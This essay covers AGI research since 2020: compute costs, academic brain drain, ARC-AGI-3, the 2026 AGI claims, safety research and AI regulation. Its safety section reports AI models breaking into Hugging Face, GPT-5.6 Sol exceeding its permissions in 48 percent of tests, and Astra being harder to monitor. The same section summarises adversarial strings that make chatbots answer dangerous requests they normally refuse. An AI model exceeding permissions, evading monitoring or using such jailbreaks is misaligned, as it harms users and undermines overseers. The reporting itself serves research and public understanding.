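A decade ago, no training run had cost as much as a million dollars. The record is now in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted estimates up to July 2026.

Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars with a simple formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

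- FLOP is the training compute.
- Peak speed is the most operations one chip can do per second. Epoch AI uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴, the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.
- Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.
- 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

If utilization is 40 percent, each chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. The table applies this rate and an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour to the legal thresholds described earlier.

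| Training compute | Legal significance | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU's rough sign of a general-purpose model | 70,000 | $140,000 | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties in the EU | 7 million | $14 million | 8 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | "Frontier model" in California | 70 million | $140 million | 80 years |

A university that spent $10 million a year on computing for AI could afford about 70 training runs a year at the lowest threshold, so it could build general-purpose models, at least by the EU's rough test. Reaching California's threshold once would take its entire computing budget for 14 years.

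This still understates the gap, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for basic research, smaller experiments and generating training data. The university with $10 million a year would need 50 years to match the spending on final runs and 500 years to match the whole amount.

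Companies' computing budgets have grown greatly since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the university's annual budget in a little over two hours. Part of this spending pays for answering customers' questions rather than for research, but a company can move chips between the two in a way that a university cannot.

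The difference in equipment is just as large. Epoch AI estimates, based on what OpenAI disclosed about the electrical capacity of its data centers, that the company had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips. If all of them could work on one model at 40 percent utilization, they would reach California's threshold in about 41 hours, compared with 80 years for the university's 100 chips. OpenAI would not do this, since it needs many of its chips for other work.

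However, a university does not have to repeat every experiment. If most of the cost of building a model goes to finding out what works, a team that learns this from others can build a similar model for a fraction of the price. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It performs about as well on several tests as Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI with nearly 90 times as many weights. OLMo's developers achieved this partly by selecting their training data more carefully. Good methods can therefore make up for some missing computing power, but copying them depends on companies revealing what they did, and companies are revealing less.

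### Revenue that pays for research

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the growth in corporate projects might be an early sign of the commercial incentive Baum had asked about, or just reflect general enthusiasm for AI. Later revenue figures strongly support the commercial explanation.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are "run rates", which scale a company's recent revenue up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. Anthropic, for example, ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but had projected only about $4.5 billion in revenue for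 the year.

The companies' revenue does not cover all their costs. Epoch AI cites an "optimistic" projection in which Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, not counting interest, taxes and the declining value of its assets. Investors make up the difference because they expect revenue to keep growing. If they stopped expecting that, companies would have to cut back, and universities might find it easier to hire researchers and rent chips.

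A company that builds a better model gets more customers, and their payments and the investment they attract help fund a larger model. For the same achievement, a university laboratory gets a well-regarded paper and perhaps another grant of about the same size. Companies could therefore keep building larger models even as training costs rose far beyond any normal research grant.

### Pay and the movement of researchers

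In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. They matched the names on published papers to confidential government records of jobs and earnings, so they could keep following people who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

Nearly half of these researchers were already outside universities in 2001, long before companies took the lead in general AI. The study defines "industry" as any employer outside higher education, including nonprofit laboratories. But people enter the data only after publishing a paper, which leaves out company engineers who never publish. The share for 2019 also predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed.

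Pay diverged most among the highest earners. Adjusted for inflation, earnings for the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those for the top 1 percent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between them grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.55 million. More recently, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). Per year, that is over a hundred times what top academics earned in 2021, even allowing for inflation, but very few people receive such offers.

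Researchers began leaving universities for industry at a faster rate around 2017, when the transformer paper appeared. Young researchers accounted for the increase, and most went to large, established companies rather than start-ups. According to 爱范儿's account of the same study, researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones, and about 70 percent of those who left were still at companies five years later.

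After moving permanently to companies, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. Their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Company secrecy could explain the fall in publishing, but people who already wanted to build products may also have been more likely to leave academia.

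New graduates have also shifted toward industry. In 2011, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6 percent to academia. By 2022, 70.7 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia, according to AI Index figures quoted by 爱范儿. This shift affects universities for decades, because today's graduates would otherwise be training students in the 2040s.

Established professors are leaving too. 爱范儿 reported in July 2026 that The Atlantic had counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, published that month, the Chinese financial journalist 张 summarized an investigation by the technology publication The Information. The investigation found that Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had just joined Meta, and that Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google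 DeepMind on sabbatical.

Many of these professors are on leave from their universities and have not resigned. A Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review named four such academics at AI companies, including the economist Anton Korinek. In principle this could help universities, since professors would return with knowledge of the frontier and teach it to students. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described that cycle to The Information but expected most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said that after using a company's resources, he would find it very hard to return to working with graduate students who had little equipment.

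Professors disagree about whether joint university-company posts are also becoming rarer. Some told Fortune (2025) that nothing had changed, while an academic at New York University said companies now offered millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

Gonzalez's comment suggests that higher salaries alone would not bring people back. Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind because she needed its data, computing power and budget for research on the safety of frontier models. Company employees can also use unreleased models. Frazier (September 2026) wrote in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers were working with models months ahead of the public frontier. University researchers would therefore still be studying older systems even if they had high salaries and plenty of chips.

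### Public computing for universities

The main US program for reducing the computing gap is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply to use computers, data and AI models from government agencies, universities and companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that the NSF is making it permanent.

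In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations with a partner center in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for an online portal, training, technical support and coordination between the organizations that provide computing. It does not pay for a large new supply of chips, so the $7 million a year does not measure how much computing researchers receive.

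The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects, some of which might have been impossible without the pilot. It helped researchers who had almost no access to AI chips, but giving many teams some computing power is a different goal from building a frontier model.

A hypothetical example shows the conflict between those goals. If a public program divided 9,000 H100 chips equally among 900 teams, each team would get ten chips and, at 40 percent utilization, would need nearly ten months to train a model with 10²³ operations. If one team had all 9,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven months, but the other 899 teams would have to wait. The model might also be well behind the frontier when it was finished.

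Public computing would address only some of the reasons researchers leave universities. It could give a professor enough chips to test an idea at a larger scale, but it would not match company salaries or provide access to unreleased models. Akcigit and colleagues argue that public computing and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. That seems plausible for work that needs hundreds of chips, but much less plausible for a frontier project that needs a hundred thousand.

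NAIRR also depends partly on the companies whose advantage it is meant to reduce. More than 25 private partners contribute to it, making the program larger than public money alone would allow. But a researcher investigating a company's models might prefer not to rely on that company's computers. A government could avoid this by buying its own chips, but that would be much more expensive.

### China's state-backed institutes

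In the United States, the government mostly supports AGI research indirectly, through grants and shared computers. Military research agencies funded several of the American academic projects in the 2020 survey, mainly for basic science. In China, the state also runs some of the research itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two AGI projects based entirely within a government in 2020, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence. Both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research organization.

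Both projects had worked with a Chinese military medical academy, but the survey found no public evidence that any country's armed forces were pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. It could not rule out secret programs. Six of the nine projects in which China took part also involved the United States, so the survey did not find a simple contest between the two countries.

Beijing also has institutes that don't fit the American model of a university laboratory or a private company. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, has AGI as its stated purpose and works closely with the city's leading universities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, left a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, to set it up. He has argued for systems that learn many tasks from small amounts of data, instead of ever larger language models.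 A state-backed institute can pursue such an approach for years without selling anything, though it depends on officials' continued confidence.

Stanford HAI found that government institutions produced 25.1 percent of China's AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 18 percent. But most of China's notable models come from companies, as in the United States. Alibaba made 11 in 2025 and DeepSeek made four. These companies have much less income to spend on research than their American rivals. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

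The Chinese government can directly influence part of the country's AGI research through state institutes, because it can set their goals and decide what they publish. Although it has more power over companies than most Western governments do, its influence over Alibaba and DeepSeek depends more on regulation, funding and informal pressure.

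## Since 2020: what university researchers still contribute

Researchers outside companies rarely build the largest models now, but they still define AGI, design tests for it, develop theory, try designs that need less computing power, and look for faults in the models that companies build. Nonprofits and independent researchers do much of this work alongside universities.

### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and published a set of puzzles as a test. Like Legg and Hutter, he thought that mastering a single game was not enough. In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions and makes new versions of the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading developers have cited their scores in the documents that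 accompany new models.

The foundation released the third version in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The version consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can press a few keys or select a square. The games have no instructions, so the player has to learn by trial and error what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a model can gain from its training data.

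Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people can solve any given game, though an average person would probably get stuck on several.

The score depends on the number of actions the AI takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it and uses the one in the middle as the baseline:

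Level score = (baseline person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100, 25, 6.25, 0 and 0 percent, and its score for the game is about 11 percent.

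This severe scoring is one reason the first results were so low. No frontier model reached 1 percent in March, and that spring The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two newer models also scored below 1 percent. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
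| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2 percent.

The last two columns differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company, keeps a model's visible replies from one move to the next but discards the hidden reasoning it produces before each reply. OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarize older material when it ran short of space. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it needed a common setup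 to compare companies fairly. By September, however, the foundation was publishing both kinds of score.

Publishing both scores was sensible, because a customer wants to know what a product can do with all its features, while someone comparing companies needs the same conditions for each. But the standard score partly measures note-taking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2 percent with its reasoning switched off and only 17.5 percent with reasoning set to "low". This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which it gets to keep. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent on every setting.

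University researchers have contributed mainly by building harnesses. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, a team that included people from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened on screen, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that this method scored about 99 percent in July, when the best official score was 7.8 percent. However, the team used the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and replayed games with low scores using another model or setting. Harnesses may also work on some games and fail on others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

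With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected the opposite, that AI would need many more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games. But Astra cost much more than people did. If the test set still had the 55 games described in March, the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 a game, while a person who finished a game cost the foundation about $18.

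ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, and said before anyone came close to a perfect score that even that would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-life situations. The foundation plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### The claims of September 2026

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Brockman, who had left the question to users when he spoke to reporters, said in an interview that he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI or named a test for it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, as accusing Huang of "a takeover of a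 scientific question by corporate fiat".

The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conference and journal, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years. The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, graduating from a university as a robot student, and Nilsson's test of doing the jobs people are paid to do. One of the newest entries is a set of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

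Some of the evidence came from models other than Astra. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check. The society pointed out that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. Without that rule, a company could claim AGI by combining the best results of models that never worked together.

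Astra scored 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on tasks using ordinary computer software and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. The two lower scores probably matter more than the mathematics score under a definition of AGI based on economically valuable work, like the one in OpenAI's charter. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

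The AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Its comparison therefore shows that Huang's claim lacked support, not that it was false. The society is also not neutral, since many AGI researchers have spent their careers on rival designs.

Forrester, a consultancy, thinks independent critics keep raising the standard for AGI. Marcus had helped to write the hundred-point definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in September he relied on the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. That criticism of the tasks is fair, since they include writing Pulitzer-caliber books. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, so they did not raise the standard in response to Astra.

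Other specialists disagreed about what generality requires. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when models mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole Internet first. Better test scores would not settle their dispute, because Agüera y Arcas is judging what a model can do and Bach is judging how it learned to do it. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

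### What researchers expected

In March 2025 AAAI published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76 percent of those who responded thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Results since then count against much of that skepticism. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These results make it much harder to argue that the current approach was close to its limits in 2025. They don't show that the 76 percent were wrong, because people still disagree about whether any system is AGI.

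The answer also depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which reasons step by step before answering, in September 2024, so the phrase could have included both methods. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that larger models trained on more text still do poorly on even the 2019 puzzles unless they also reason this way. Respondents who doubted that bigger models and more text would be enough may have been right, but any who expected reasoning models to stall as well now look mistaken.

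More recent forecasts seem to show a large gap between outside experts and company staff. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. Anthropic (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

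These answers can all be correct. A discovery requires brilliance in one field, while the panel's milestone requires AI to be better than top professionals in every field. For example, AI could outperform the best chemists in 2029 but not the best diplomats until 2050.

Anthropic also asked American adults its question, and only 39 percent expected such an ability by 2030. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mostly about the future. Company staff can see unreleased models, which should help them forecast, but they also have a reason to expect rapid progress because their employer's value depends on it. The outside panel answered in April and May, when every frontier model still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The panel might give earlier dates now.

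### Whether AGI should be the goal

Some researchers think the field should stop aiming at AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and more than a dozen colleagues made this case in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), which describes six "traps".

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" first warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Salvaggio, a co-author, gives the example of a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Their description of AGI shifted from AI that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested another standard, which is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

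A vague goal also makes for bad science, because almost any improvement can count as progress toward it. It can hide disagreements about values too. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), Blili-Hamelin argued that calling a machine intelligent involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, used to work on technology meant to help people who need assistance, and she thinks the pursuit of AGI pushes such work aside.

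The other traps concern how goals are chosen and who chooses them. Money and readily available data can make a goal popular whatever its merits. People may leave hard decisions to AGI, for example by using more energy now and expecting AGI to solve climate change later. Labor unions have had little say in AGI development, even though its stated purpose is to transform work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set more specific goals and to involve other disciplines and the people affected. Many AI researchers share at least part of this view. In the AAAI survey, 77 percent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

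One possible reply is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin acknowledged that all the scientific problems also exist elsewhere in AI, although the vagueness of AGI makes them worse. He was also surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were. ARC-AGI-3 shows that research on AGI can be specific. The foundation published its scoring rule in advance and made a testable prediction about efficiency, which turned out to be false. Greater precision doesn't answer the objection about values, since a precise test can still measure something that matters little to most people.

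Others defend AGI as a goal that inspires ambitious research. Salvaggio replies that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems to work on. The results of 2026 are a better defense, because general models have solved specific problems that nobody designed them for, including some of the hardest in mathematics. These results weaken the case against waiting for general systems to solve problems when people agree on what a correct answer is, but do little to weaken it for questions such as how to share the costs of climate policy, where people don't agree.

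If academics gave up the subject, companies would still pursue AGI, and people like Huang would have even more freedom to decide what the term means.

### Theory and other designs

Theory from the early AGI community still influences new designs. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence favors agents that prefer simple explanations. Case and Danger applied the same principle to the second version of Chollet's puzzles in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

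Their program, AlexNot, works without a neural network by generating possible rules as short computer programs, varying the promising ones, and keeping those that describe the examples most compactly. "Turn every shape a quarter turn" is far shorter than a list of where each colored square ends up, so AlexNot keeps that rule.

AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles at a cost of $35 per million puzzles. People can also read every step of its reasoning, which they can't do with a neural network. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53 percent. The best systems score much higher, with the 2026 winner reaching 91.25 percent on the private puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic methods could make neural systems cheaper and easier to understand, but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

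Small neural networks are another alternative. Faisal reports that one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the same kind of puzzle. The network is tiny by the standards of language models, and a university could easily afford to train it.

Researchers can get much further by adapting a model that a company has released. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open language model with 176 billion weights until it ran on a single graphics card. In nine hours, with no Internet connection, it scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Frieder built the system for the competition, so its score is not comparable with those of general-purpose products. The system also depended on someone else paying to train the original model and releasing it for free.

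### Safety research and the cost of secrecy

Open models matter for safety research too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, looked for strings of characters that would make a chatbot answer dangerous requests it normally refused. Their method required access to a model's weights, so they developed the strings on open models. Many also worked on commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Academics can find serious faults in closed models this way, but only when the open models are similar enough.

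Secrecy makes other faults harder to find. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The puzzles use that numbering, but the foundation's instructions had not mentioned it. This strongly suggested that the model had seen similar puzzles in training, which would make its score less impressive. The foundation discovered this because it could read the model's reasoning, but it could not see the reasoning that Astra carried forward when it scored 99.9 percent.

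Outsiders must also take many of the companies' safety results on trust. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Axios reported that OpenAI also acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in some evaluations. An independent group would need access to the test, and preferably to the model's reasoning, to find out whether Astra behaves as well in other situations that could lead it to misbehave.

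Even testing a public model can be expensive. The foundation ran Astra at six reasoning levels on each of two harnesses, at a total listed cost of about $359,000, more than many professors have for a whole research project. Professors cannot test a company's unreleased models, such as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whatever their budget.

### The DeepMind Institute

Some companies also publish scholarship about AGI's effects on society. On September 16, 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by its own researchers and outsiders. The first essays covered economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access to AI and human flourishing (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

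The DeepMind Institute's managing editor is Shane Legg, who helped name AGI and is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. His fellow directors are Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chair, and James Manyika, a Google executive. The institute defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. It acknowledges that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expects those gaps to close soon (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

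The paper comes from DeepMind, whose staff have an advantage over most academics because they can study models and data that outsiders never see. They also don't simply repeat the industry's boldest claims. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI, and that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". But Google competes with OpenAI, so it has reasons to deny that a rival reached AGI first.

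The institute states that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". That lets authors disagree with the company, but the three directors who run the platform all work for Google or DeepMind. A university can also put pressure on its researchers, but it usually has no product whose sales depend on their conclusions. The institute would better establish its independence by publishing an outsider's criticism of Google's own models, along with the data readers would need to check it.

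## Since 2016: rules for AI systems in use

Outside researchers who find faults in an AI system can't make anyone fix them, but governments can. Most government rules for existing systems are use-based, meaning the duties depend on what people use a system for. For example, face-matching software might be subject to few rules when people use it to sort holiday photos, but strict ones when police use it to identify suspects.

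Such a rule needs a known use, identifiable people at risk, evidence of harm, a responsible firm, and a regulator able to act. Software that ranks job applicants can meet all these conditions. Its use is known, the applicants are at risk, and comparing its rejection rates for men and women can provide evidence of harm. The law can hold the employer or the developer responsible, and a government agency can investigate. A future system that might escape human control met almost none of these conditions in the 2010s, so officials had a much stronger basis for regulating software used in hiring or sentencing.

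### The COMPAS study

Evidence of harm is often the hardest of these to get. A person with a bad score can't tell how the software scored everyone else, so discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone collects many cases.

Many American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. A month later, Kate Crawford cited the finding when she argued that superintelligence was a distraction.

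For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used a public records request to get COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. They matched names and dates of birth with criminal records to find out who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their main analysis covered about 7,000 people.

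These predictions were right 61 percent of the time, but predictions of violent crime were right only 20 percent of the time. A higher-risk score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but the mistakes were very different for the two groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with higher-risk scores, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with higher-risk scores | 45% | 23% |
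| Of those who reoffended, share with lower-risk scores | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the program was fair because a given score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. ProPublica answered that the program's fairness looked very different to the defendants, particularly those wrongly labeled as future criminals. COMPAS had put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, compared with 35 percent of white defendants.

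Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The extra reoffenders made higher-risk scores look more reliable than they were. They had little effect on ProPublica's main finding, because the gap it reported was in mistakes about people who did not reoffend.

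### Why the fairness measures conflict

Northpointe and ProPublica used different measures of fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic program can satisfy every such measure at once.

Suppose a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B. Statisticians call these proportions base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
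|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Of those flagged, share who reoffend | 75% | 75% |
| Of those who reoffend, share the program misses | 40% | 40% |
| Of those who do not reoffend, share flagged | 20% | 5% |

The program's flags are equally reliable for both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The program could equalize these rates by flagging 16 of the 80 people in group B who will not reoffend. Then only 12 of the 28 people flagged in group B, or 43 percent, would reoffend, and a flag would be much less reliable there than in group A.

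A formula shows why adjusting the program can't remove the conflict:

False-flag rate = r × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

- p is the group's base rate.
- r is the share of reoffenders that the program flags.
- v is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In the example, r is 0.6 and v is 0.75, so r × (1 − v)/v is 0.2 for both groups. The last term, p/(1 − p), is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false-flag rates are 20 percent and 5 percent. If r and v are the same for both groups but p is not, the false-flag rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender.

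Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They also showed that "statistical parity", which requires the average score to be the same in both groups, conflicts with the other measures when base rates differ.

American employment law uses a measure close to statistical parity. Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", regulators have reason to investigate when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If the program in the example were choosing whom to release, it would select 60 percent of group A and 84 percent of group B. The ratio is 0.71, which is below four-fifths even though the program is equally reliable for both groups.

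A legislature that wants to ban "biased" software therefore has to choose a measure of bias, and that choice depends partly on whose mistakes matter most. It also has to decide whether to trust the base rates. The COMPAS study, for example, could count only arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, the group's measured reoffending rate is too high, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will still treat that group's members unfairly.

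### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed law that regulates AI by how it is used. If a software company in Lyon sells a supermarket chain a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, the Act calls the software company the "provider" and the supermarket chain the "deployer". The rules relevant to this case do not apply yet.

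1. The provider states the program's intended purpose. The Act counts sales material as well as the instructions, so the provider can't advertise a program for ranking applicants and deny that purpose in the manual.
2. The purpose determines the risk class. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some systems on the list can escape the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow clerical task. A program that builds profiles of applicants cannot.
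3. Before selling the program, the provider has to assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and make the program keep logs. It must also design the program so that a person can understand its output and overrule it.
4. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets these requirements. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products and registers the program in an EU database.
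5. The supermarket chain must follow the instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the program and keep its logs for at least six months. It also has to tell applicants that it is using the program to help make decisions about them.
6. Both companies monitor the program in use. The provider must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. National authorities can demand documents, order the program off the market and impose fines.

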